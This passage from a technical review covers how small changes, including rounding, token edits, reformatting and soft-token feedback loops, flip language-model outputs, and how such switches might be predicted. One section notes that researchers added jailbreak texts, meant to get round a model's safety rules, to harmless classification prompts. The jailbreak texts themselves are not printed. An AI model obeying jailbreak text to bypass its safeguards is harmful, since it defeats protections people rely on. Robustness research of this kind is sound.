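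Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences and delayed the first repeat. When Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs with sampling, exact paragraph repeats were uncommon within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often repeated. Longer sentences tended to have more variants, but only weakly in some collections.

These cycles are weaker evidence about ordinary generation than they may seem. Each round keeps only one sentence, and the task allows few acceptable replies, so the state is small. The argument about repeating windows is strongest for small states. An ordinary answer keeps all its earlier text and can move on to a new subject.

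### One loop that does both

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoids the problem of discrete tokens by never choosing one. At each step, he averages the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average, which he calls a soft token, back as the next input. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and vectors e_1 and e_2, the next input is 0.6 × e_1 + 0.4 × e_2.

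The prompt stays the same, and each soft token replaces the previous one, so the context never grows. The whole state is a single vector, which has 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely. Two such vectors can be arbitrarily close, so the Lyapunov exponent has its usual meaning.

Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector that he added to the hidden states at a middle layer. In the region he examined most closely, 30% of the settings met his test for chaos, which required an exponent above 0.001 and no cycle of up to 32 steps. He followed 192 of these chaotic runs for 100,000 steps. In 143, no cycle appeared. The other 49 settled after 600 to 97,500 steps, so a run that looks chaotic may just be slow to settle.

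Changing the temperature alone, without steering, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. The largest exponents in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were between 0.30 and 0.88, so a difference of one millionth would grow to one in roughly 15 to 50 steps.

At other settings, the loop settles into a cycle. Reading off the most probable token at each step may then give "is it is it" indefinitely. Jones proved that two stable cycles exist at one setting. One produces "is it", and the other produces a blank line followed by "The existence". The starting vector determines which cycle the loop enters, so a system can settle and still be sensitive to its starting point. If the starting vector is near the boundary between those that lead to one cycle and those that lead to the other, a tiny change to it can replace one text with the other.

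Conversely, a positive exponent, which indicates chaos, doesn't guarantee that even one token will change. Jones found 182 chaotic settings along one range of temperatures, and in 65 of them the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the probabilities kept varying. In the clearest case, the probability of the top token at one position ranged from 0.235 to 0.254, but it always remained the most probable.

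### Why the loop is most sensitive near a tie

One step of the loop turns a small difference δ into approximately DF × δ, where DF is the loop's derivative:

DF = (1/T) × Σ_p × J

J describes how far the final hidden state moves when the input moves. Σ_p, the covariance of the token vectors, describes how widely the vectors of the probable tokens are spread around their average. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when several tokens with very different vectors share the probability. The formula has this form in models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens.

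When there are only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the size of Σ_p / T is p(1 − p) / T times the squared distance between the tokens' vectors. The table gives p(1 − p) / T for an exact tie and for a margin of 0.5 between the top two tokens.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 2 × 10^−20 |

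At an exact tie, both probabilities are one half at any temperature, so the factor grows in proportion to 1/T. With a margin of 0.5, lowering the temperature also makes the loop more sensitive at first. Lowering it further reduces the sensitivity, because the leading token takes almost all the probability and p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T grows. As the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity becomes concentrated at the switching point.

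Jones uses the formula to explain why the loop settles at both extremes of temperature. When T is very high, the factor 1/T shrinks every difference, and all runs approach one resting state. When T is close to zero, the loop approaches greedy decoding. Each input is then one of a limited number of token vectors, so the loop must eventually repeat, as long as no exact ties occur. In runs without steering, Jones found chaos between these extremes, at temperatures from about 0.6 to 1.9 in four models he examined in detail. These temperatures don't carry over directly to sampled text, because the loop involves no random draw.

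Competition between tokens also explains most of the effect of steering in Qwen2.5-0.5B. At the same temperature, the step from hidden state to soft token stretched differences about 13 times as much in chaotic runs as in runs with little or no steering. The rest of the network stretched them by about the same amount in both. This supports part of the near-tie account, since differences grow where several tokens have a real chance of being chosen. But competition alone is not enough to produce chaos. Jones proved that a loop of this kind could neither cycle nor become chaotic if the network passed its input straight through to the scoring step.

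### A different batch and the limits of the loop

Changing how a server batches requests changes the rounding, which is a convenient way to disturb the loop very slightly. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout between runs. After about 1,000 steps, the most probable tokens of the two runs differed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. When he kept the layout the same, each pair of runs was identical to the last bit. The chaotic loops separated about when expected from their exponents, which is good evidence that the rounding differences grew as the theory predicts.

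The contrast depends on very precise arithmetic. In bfloat16, nearly all the runs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones.

Some practical methods also feed soft tokens back to the model. One of them, Soft Thinking, keeps the growing context that Jones's loop leaves out. On 256 school maths problems, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Soft Thinking and 2.3% with ordinary greedy reasoning. When Jones fed back just the most probable token within the same procedure, 17.6% of the answers still changed. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the procedure, which solved less than a third of the problems, rather than from the averaging.

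Jones says his loop differs from ordinary generation, where the context grows, and he does not claim that sampled text is chaotic in the same sense. A longer memory doesn't necessarily remove the chaos. When Qwen2.5-7B received its last 8 or 16 soft tokens instead of only the last one, chaos appeared at more than four-fifths of the temperatures tested, up from one-third. But that memory was still limited, and the model never selected a token.

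Jones also tested whether chaos in the soft-token loop was linked to ordinary sampled answers, using 4,000 two-digit multiplication problems. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which the loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once he controlled for problem difficulty.

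## How switching points in prompts are found and how common they are

A prompt can be close to a switching point in two senses. The margin between its top two tokens may be narrow, or some small edit may change the top token, however wide the margin. If the near-tie account is right, prompts that are close in one sense should usually be close in the other. Researchers can test this by editing prompts, but the number of switching points they find depends heavily on how they choose the edits.

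### Sweeping one value in the prompt

The simplest search changes one part of a prompt in small steps and compares the outputs. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* by putting successive whole numbers before "is larger than 42. True or False?" A model that can compare numbers should change its answer just after 42.

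At each point between two neighbouring numbers, they compared the model's texts for the three numbers on the left with its texts for the three on the right, using about 10,000 ten-token texts per number. Their measure reflects how confidently an ideal guesser could assign a text to the correct side. If P_left(x) and P_right(x) are the average probabilities of text x on the two sides, the guesser's confidence in "left" is

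q(x) = P_left(x) / (P_left(x) + P_right(x))

The dissimilarity D is the average of 2q(x) − 1 over texts from the left and 1 − 2q(x) over texts from the right, with equal weight for each side. It is 0 if the two sides produce the same texts equally often and 1 if they have no text in common.

D can be high even when the most probable answer stays the same. The table gives D for three invented cases in which the model can only answer "True" or "False".

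| Probability of "True", left | Probability of "True", right | Does the top answer change? | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | No | 0.21 |

The measure finds places where the output distribution changes quickly, but a researcher still has to check which answer ranks first on each side.

D had a clear peak around 42 in two chat-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3. It stayed flat in the base versions of Mistral and Llama 3 and in four Pythia models, so their answers did not change abruptly at 42.

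A second sweep used only a number as the prompt. All four Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues attribute this peak to the tokenizer, which uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two for numbers from 2021 upwards. The Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenizers follow different rules, had no peak there.

These sweeps can locate an abrupt change along a chosen series of prompts, but they can't show how common such changes are, because the question about 42 has a threshold built into it. Arnold and colleagues also ran sweeps over sampling temperature.

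### Following a continuous path

Researchers can fill the gaps between prompts by blending input vectors. If two prompts differ in one token, with vectors e_A and e_B, the blended vector is

e(λ) = (1 − λ) × e_A + λ × e_B

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, blended "apples" with "bananas" in the question "Are apples red?" Llama 3's answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no", so the two must have tied somewhere on the way.

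A model can also give answers along the path that it gives at neither end. When the prompt asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, the answers from Llama 3 and several other models changed from "red" to "green" to "yellow", so the path had at least two switching points.

Marro and colleagues also varied how much weight a token receives in attention, which they call its duration. They gave Llama 3 a sentence that repeats "apple" four times and asked how many fruits it mentions. As they reduced the weight of the repeated word, the model's answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 counting tasks of this kind, models gave an average of about 2.9 distinct answers per task, compared with the one expected if only the number of tokens mattered.

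Bisection can locate a tie on such a path. Let g(λ) be the logit of the first prompt's top token minus the highest logit among the other tokens. If the second prompt has a different top token, g is positive at λ = 0 and negative at λ = 1. The sign of g at the midpoint shows which half contains a sign change, and each repetition halves the interval. The table shows bisection on an invented example in which g crosses zero at λ = 0.3636.

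| Step | λ tested | Sign of g | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | − | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | + | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | − | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | + | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.3643 | − | 0.3633 to 0.3643 |

Ten bisection steps narrow the location to 1/1,024 of the path. The search should compare the first token with every other token, because "red" and "yellow" could tie at a point where "green" ranks above both. Bisection finds only one switching point, so a careful search would first test evenly spaced values of λ.

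Rounding limits how precisely the switching point can be located. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment, the smallest change in the margin in bfloat16 was 0.0625. If the margin g falls steadily by 5 along the path, its computed value can stay the same over more than 1% of the path, about thirteen times the width of the interval left after ten steps. Ten steps are therefore useful only in a more precise format such as float32.

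Every path between two prompts with different top tokens contains a tie, so finding one this way does not mean the original prompt is fragile. A real edit replaces the whole vector, going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 in one step, so the top token changes whether the tie is at λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.99.

Liang and colleagues instead assign every prompt a "decision potential", the squared difference between the log-probabilities of its two most likely outputs. For a single token at T = 1, this is the margin squared, so a margin of 0.2 gives 0.04 and a margin of 3 gives 9. Switching points are the prompts where the potential is zero.

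One run of the model is enough to calculate the potential for single tokens. For whole texts, Liang and colleagues sample many outputs and compare the two most probable ones they find. With 10,000 samples per prompt, the error in the potential was below 64 in about 90% of cases. A potential of 64 means one text is about 3,000 times as probable as the other, so an error of that size could make it impossible to tell a tie from a very clear preference.

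On a set of harmful requests, models had lower potentials after safety training than before it. Liang and colleagues associate the low values with refusals. Two differently worded refusals could easily be almost equally probable, and crossing the boundary between them would then change little besides the wording.

### Deleting single tokens

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a program that generates puzzles about cause and effect. They ran each question 100 times, then deleted one token at a time and ran every shortened version 100 times, so a 150-token question would need 15,100 runs.

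GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0%, although the word doesn't affect the calculation. On another question of almost the same form, its accuracy was initially 8%, and many different deletions raised it to nearly 100%.

If the answer is a single token and the runs used a temperature of 1, the prompt in the first of these flips was far from a tie, even though a one-token change reversed the answer. A hundred correct answers in a row would be unlikely if the true rate were below 97%. Going from 97% to 3% changes the gap between the two answers' logits by about 7, from 3.5 in favour of the right answer to 3.5 against it. At a lower temperature, smaller gaps could produce the same result, and with greedy decoding even a near-tie could.

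Clarke and colleagues drew these examples from CLADDER's "marginal" questions. "Marginal" here refers to overall probabilities, so they did not select questions on which the model was undecided. They show a random sample of 25 in an appendix, but present the effects as coloured maps and give no overall flip rate. The "hard-working" case shows that such switches exist, but not how often they occur.

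The type of question may also make switching points more likely. Clarke and colleagues found that simple patterns in CLADDER's wording often reveal the answer, and they suspect that models learned these patterns from published copies of the data. When they removed the causal background or the description of how the variables affect one another, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model that depends on surface patterns might well give the same answer when a premise is missing but make a mistake when a single word is. Reasoning before the answer may help, since GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on marginal questions without it and 99.1% with a medium amount.

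### Random and targeted replacements

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random token replacements, which test a typical change, with a targeted search for the worst change. The comparison used the same positions in 300 Wikipedia passages for both methods, with four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen models.

Their targeted search uses the gradient, which describes how a small change in each number of a token's input vector would affect the loss. The loss is a measure of how improbable the model finds the text. For a replacement token, the estimated change in the loss is

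(e_new − e_old) · gradient

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Chan and colleagues therefore used the estimate to shortlist 50 replacements, tested each, and kept the one that increased the loss most.

To measure how much the model's continuation changed, they then counted the edits needed to turn one version into the other and divided by the length of the longer one. The table gives the range across the six models.

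| Share of input tokens selected | Random replacement | Targeted replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.24–0.26 |
| 30% | 0.57–0.58 | 0.61–0.64 |

The targeted replacements caused more change in every model, so which tokens are replaced matters as well as how many. But the difference was modest. At 5%, random replacements caused about 70% as much change as targeted ones, and at 30% they caused about 90% as much.

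The experiment probably underestimates how well a search for switching points could work, because it maximised the loss over the whole passage. A direct search would use the gradient of the margin between the top two tokens to choose the replacement expected to reduce that margin most. The edit distance also doesn't show how many flips occurred, since a single early flip may change everything after it.

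### Rewording and reformatting

Most people are more likely to change a prompt's layout or wording than to replace its tokens at random. Sclar and colleagues (2024) showed that changes to capital letters, spaces or separators could greatly change models' scores. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested 24 versions of prompts for 11 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with the temperature set to zero.

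Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000 answers (at least 4.5%) from the version of ChatGPT in use at the time. Asking for the answer in a particular format, such as a Python list, changed at least 10%. Some of the changes after an added space may come from rounding on the server. Running the unchanged prompt twice would measure how many.

Accuracy was 78.6% with the original prompt, 78.5% with a space at the start and 78.4% with a space at the end. At least 500 answers changed, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out, as they did when Du and colleagues changed the number format.

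Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, extended such tests to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (both 2025). They applied many small changes to well-known benchmarks. Of the altered questions sampled for checking, 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

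| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Extra symbols did little harm to the two commercial models, but typos and similar changes affected them about as much as they affected the open ones. The table gives the worst change in each group, so a typical change would do less harm. Most paraphrases had little effect, perhaps because GPT-4o, which wrote them, made the questions more standard. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

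Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variance in most open models' results, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. This share of the variance can be much larger than the share of questions with unstable answers. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten right in half of the prompt versions. Its average accuracy is 0.95, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The ten unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 53% of the total.

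The share is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt version only once. For models that sample their answers, they could not separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Some of this sensitivity may come from the way a program marks the answers. If an added line break makes a model write "The answer is B" instead of "B", a strict program may mark a correct answer wrong. This is still a switching point because the first token changed, but the model's answer is B in both cases.

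Salinas and Morstatter added "jailbreaks", texts meant to get round a model's safety rules, to prompts for harmless classification tasks. Two of them made about 90% of ChatGPT's responses invalid, mostly because it refused to answer, and accuracy fell to 6.3% and 4.1%. With so few valid responses, those scores are almost no evidence of whether the model's judgement of a film review, for example, had changed.

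The objection is weaker for their other results, because they counted invalid responses separately and tried to read answers in faulty formats. ChatGPT also scored highest, at 79.6%, when they specified no format. The answer then usually appeared within a longer text, where a strict program should have had the most trouble finding it.

Marking answers only as right or wrong can also hide switches, for example when a model moves from one wrong option to another. The best check would be to have a person or a second model read both complete answers and decide whether they agree. Clarke and colleagues use yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for confusion, and describe the model's answer to the "hard-working" question as reversed rather than unreadable.

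### The case that small edits rarely matter

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved that changing a small enough fraction of a long prompt has little effect on a transformer's next-token probabilities, provided the last token stays the same. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, each next-token probability differs by at most ε between them. If one token leads all others by more than 2ε after the first prompt, it is therefore also the most likely token after the second.

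The result follows from the fact that attention takes a weighted average. The proof requires the position information in the network to stay within fixed limits, as it does in most current designs. The weights before averaging then lie between a smallest value c and a largest value C, however long the prompt is. If a fraction δ of the positions changes, their share of the total weight is at most

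δC / (δC + (1 − δ)c)

This share approaches zero as δ does. Pasten and colleagues show that the argument carries over from one layer to the next, even though changing an early token also affects later positions.

The theorem does not specify how small δ has to be, and the ratio of C to c matters a great deal. If one token in a prompt of 100 changes, that token can have at most 2.9% of the weight when C is three times c, but up to 91% when C is 1,000 times c, so a single token could still dominate the result.

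The theorem also does not cover many ordinary edits. Deleting "hard" shortens the prompt and moves every later token forward one place, so the original and edited prompts differ at almost every position after the deletion. Adding a space can also change the prompt's length or its last token.

Pasten and colleagues gave models a prompt of 190 zeros and an instruction to continue the sequence. They changed one zero to a one at a random position and repeated this 100 times, and the next token stayed the same in every model. Even with nine changed symbols, most models always predicted the same next token. Changes had the most effect near the end of the sequence and almost none near the start.

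This is good evidence that a single edit can be harmless, but this prompt makes that result much more likely. Another zero is the obvious continuation after almost 190 zeros, and no single symbol carries much information.

Pasten and colleagues' second test used changes that should alter the answer. They took 100 Python functions, introduced a syntax error into each by altering a single token, and asked models whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B gave different answers to the correct and faulty versions in only 21% of cases, and Phi-4 never did, which shows that a model can also fail by not changing its answer. Pasten and colleagues attribute the unchanged answers to continuity, but a model that can't recognise syntax errors would also give the same answer to both versions, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

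### Which rates can be compared

The studies differ in what they change and what they count.

| Study | Change | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and Morstatter | One space added | At least 4.5% | Changed answers |
| Salinas and Morstatter | Output format named | At least 10% | Changed answers |
| Romanou and colleagues | Worst word-level change, Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | Net loss of accuracy |
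| Chan and colleagues | 5% of tokens replaced at random | 0.18 | Edit distance between continuations |
| Pasten and colleagues | One of 190 zeros changed | 0% | Changed next tokens |
| Pasten and colleagues | One code token changed, Llama-3-8B | 21% | Changed answers |

Salinas and Morstatter's two rates are directly comparable because they come from the same model and tasks. Models can also be compared fairly within *Brittlebench*, though a high-scoring model has more correct answers that could become wrong.

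A loss of accuracy gives only a minimum for the flip rate. A model that loses 6.5 points must have changed at least 6.5% of its answers, but it could have changed far more. When Salinas and Morstatter added a space to the prompt, more than 4.5% of answers changed, while accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points. Pasten and colleagues counted changes after a single edit in both of their tests, but the edit was almost irrelevant in one and reversed the correct answer in the other.

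Rates with the same name can be based on different units. In Chan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, altering 5% of characters changed the continuation three times as much as replacing 5% of tokens (0.54 against 0.18). A 5% chance of altering each character affects about 23% of five-letter words, so the two methods did not damage the input equally.

The number of edits tried matters most. Suppose deleting any one token from a 100-token prompt has a 1% chance of changing the answer. If the chances were independent, 63% of such prompts would have at least one deletion that changes the answer (1 − 0.99^100). The true figure would be lower if these deletions cluster in certain prompts, as Clarke and colleagues' second question suggests. Most prompts could therefore have a single edit that changes the answer, even if a random edit rarely does.

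## Whether a switch can be predicted before it happens

It would help to know in advance which prompts and edits are risky, even if most prompts have some edit that would change the answer. For rounding errors, a threshold on the margin identifies most of the tokens at risk. Johnson and Huo's n* formula predicts further ahead, but it beat a simple rule in only three of 18 cases. The effects of rewording a prompt are harder to predict than those of rounding because the disturbance is larger and depends on the new wording.

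### The original margin and the internal shift

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and six rewrites of each. For example, some rewrites added a red herring, and others recast a sentence as "It is ... that". Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 (8.1%) of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions wrong.

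The simplest predictor is the margin on the original question, here the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of a wrong letter. Hu and colleagues also measured the internal shift, the distance between the model's hidden states at the last prompt token for the original and the rewrite.

They graded each predictor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful rewrite gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful rewrites have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful rewrite has the higher score in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

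| Predictor for Qwen3-32B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate from the hidden state halfway through the network | 0.683 |
| Original margin | 0.869 |
| Margin, shift halfway through, and its growth by the final layer | 0.907 |
| Margin, shift at layer 52, and its growth by layer 54 | 0.953 |

The score of 0.869 is good evidence for the near-tie account, because the original margin contains no information about the rewrite. On ReClor, a set of logical-reasoning questions, the margin scored 0.956 and beat the combined predictor fitted on MMLU (0.926), although only 15 of the 604 ReClor rewrites caused failures. With another model, Gemma 4 31B, the margin scored only 0.787 on MMLU, while the best combination scored 0.910.

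But a question's margin is the same for every rewrite, so it can't show which rewrites will do harm. Of the 93 questions with at least one harmful rewrite, 92 also had a harmless one. Hu and colleagues compared harmful and harmless rewrites of the same question. They ranked 68% of the pairs correctly using the shift at layer 52, 78% using its growth by layer 54, and 81% using both. The type of rewrite alone gave 62%. The near-tie account therefore holds only in its weaker form, because the result also depends on the edit.

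However, the internal shift gives little advance warning of a switch. The predictor that scored 0.907 uses the final layer, which already contains everything needed to compute the new answer. The one that scored 0.953 requires running 54 of the network's 64 layers, and running the remaining ten to get the answer itself would take only about a fifth more computation. In the first half of the network, the shift added little to the margin as a predictor. Hu and colleagues also chose layers 52 to 54 because they worked best on these same questions, which probably inflates the result.

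A predictor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 rewrites are harmful, and a threshold catches 90% of them while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 72 harmful rewrites and 92 harmless ones, so fewer than half of the warnings are correct. Such a predictor is still useful for finding rewrites that cause failures. When Hu and colleagues used theirs to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions, 20.0% of the rewrites it selected caused failures, compared with 2.5% of those it rated low-risk.

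Some of the rewrites may have changed what the question asked. In a later check with AI assistance, three of the six types of rewrite failed a strict test of whether the task stayed the same. Leaving out the rejected rewrites lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.957 to 0.953, but this comparison reused data from the original fitting.

### Estimating the change from the gradient

A more ambitious approach is to calculate the effect of an edit from the gradient, which Chan and colleagues used to shortlist token replacements. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply it to two prompts with the same meaning. If their hidden states at some layer are h_0 and h_1, the change in the log probability of a token y is approximately

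log p(y | h_1) − log p(y | h_0) ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient of the log probability at h_0 and Δh = h_1 − h_0. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as a straight line near h_0. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the size of the estimated change is at most

|g| × |Δh|

Suppose g = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. For a shift of length 2.5, the limit is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The shift (1.5, −2) has this length and reaches the limit, since its estimated effect is 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25. The shift (2, 1.5) is just as long, but its estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. So when the limit is high, a large change is possible, but the estimated effect can still be zero. The limit is also approximate because the expansion ignores curvature.

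Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, combining 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the states for two templates rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the distance and the gradient still grew. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they trained mostly moved images of the same class closer together.

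That contrast is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length 1 before distances were measured. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 70 must come from unscaled hidden states, which tend to get longer from layer to layer anyway. The templates also differ in what should come next. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is a more obvious continuation than it is in templates that stop after the last option.

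The experiment also lacks a comparison with prompts that differ in meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports such a comparison. Rewrites that kept the meaning changed the internal geometry strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. Both kinds of edit also changed the wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of meaning, but it suggests that a large internal shift is a poor sign that the meaning has changed.

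To test whether the shift causes the change in output, Liu and Chu replaced the hidden state for one prompt with the state for the other and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, doing this halfway through the network reduced the average gap in log probability from 2.49 to 1.06, and doing it three-quarters of the way through reduced the gap to 0.73. A smaller gap is unsurprising, since replacing the state just before the model calculates its output would remove the gap entirely. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family had only two or three models.

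The ranking of edits may be more useful in practice. In most of the models, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation or capitals, and then by replacing words with synonyms. *Brittlebench* likewise found that typos and other word-level changes reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

A flip depends on the margin, so Hu and colleagues' linear estimate uses the margin's gradient. It divides the estimated drop in the margin by the original margin, and a ratio above 1 predicts a flip. Halfway through Qwen3-32B's layers, the ratio was almost never above 1, despite the 193 failures, and it ranked cases much less accurately than the margin alone did.

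The straight-line approximation works better close to the output. At layer 54, on the ReClor questions, replacing the last token's state changed the margin by 0.90 on average, and the approximation was off by 0.18. There was a further average gap of 0.39 between the effect of replacing that state and the effect of rewriting the whole prompt, because the rest of the prompt still influences the later layers.

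### Entropy jumps in generated text

Within an answer, the usual warning sign is entropy:

H = −Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i)

The entropy H is 0.69 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.06 when they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The model already calculates these probabilities, so computing H takes almost no extra computation. It also doesn't require a second prompt or the correct answer.

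Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use entropy to improve a model's solutions. Their method repeatedly cuts a draft, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and uses the probabilities of the two versions to decide which to keep. Cutting at a decision point, such as the choice of a proof method, lets the model try a different approach. Entropy often stays high for several tokens after such a point, so the method looks for jumps in entropy from one token to the next. The probability of cutting at a position is proportional to the fourth power of the jump there, so a position with a jump three times as large is 81 times as likely to be chosen.

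To check where the cuts fell, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label them without telling it which method each cut came from. A cut counted as a decision point if a different overall approach or substantive step was possible there.

| Benchmark | Cuts at entropy jumps | Random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 19.6% | 5.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.0% | 9.3% |

Cutting the text at entropy jumps made it at least three times as likely that a cut would land on a decision point, but about four in five of the maths cuts still missed one. Larger jumps were better signals. Of the quarter of cuts with the largest jumps, 33.6% landed on a decision point in maths and 50.6% in programming.

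One reason for the misses is that a model can be uncertain about wording alone. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which create high entropy without leading to different solutions. Entropy can also be low at tokens that matter. Ruan and colleagues found that tokens essential to a solution had an average probability of about 0.9, so many of them would produce no jump in entropy.

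The labels come from a single model and show where a different choice was possible, but not whether it would have changed the final answer. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect on answers by rewriting the rest of each MATH500 solution 16 times from several positions. On average, they got about 10 different answers after the largest entropy jumps and 7.5 after the smallest. Even positions with hardly any jump led to many answers because the rewritten text contained later choices. If large jumps tend to come early in a solution, part of the difference may be because more text was rewritten after them.

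### Asking the model

*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the words that affect their output. The researchers used two Qwen-3.5 and two Gemma-3 models on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. As a model reasoned step by step, they deleted one earlier word of its reasoning at a time and checked whether the top next token changed. When it did, they showed the same model the problem, the reasoning with that word marked, and the next word, and asked whether deleting the marked word would change the next word.

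Jiang and colleagues asked only about words whose deletion had an effect, so the right answer was always yes. Depending on the model and benchmark, the Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of the words, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. Because a model that always answered yes would have made no mistakes, Gemma's lower error rates could reflect a greater tendency to say yes instead of better self-knowledge.

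Some of the flips also happened where the top two words were nearly tied, and nobody could be expected to predict those. In one case, the most likely next word was "complete" at 14.4%, followed by "significant" at 12.1%, a difference of 0.17 in natural-log probability. Deleting the word "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word.

The models may instead have been judging whether the word mattered to the argument. Three of the researchers examined 150 words that Qwen-3.5-4B had wrongly dismissed and judged 87% of them unnecessary to the reasoning. Two outside models, given the same question, also agreed fairly well with the tested models' verdicts. If the tested models had special access to their own workings, their verdicts should have been more accurate than a sensible outsider's guess, and nothing in these results suggests that they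 were.

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues deleted each word in the prompt and measured how much the average log probability of the original response changed. Among the words with a substantial effect, the models labeled between 9.1% and 68.0% as irrelevant. This is weaker evidence about switches, because a response can become less probable without any top token changing. The instructions also described common words such as "the" as almost always filler, which encouraged the models to label them irrelevant.

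*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a harder task, in which a model must alter an input to reverse its own answer. The researchers test the altered input in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the result. They judge such self-explanations unreliable.

Attention may predict a switch better than the model's own judgment does. In Qwen-3.5-4B, words whose deletion flipped the next token received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average. These figures are averages, so they don't show how often deleting a high-attention word leaves the next token unchanged.

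### Whether, where and which way

The predictors answer different questions, so their scores don't form a single ranking.

| Signal | What it requires | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
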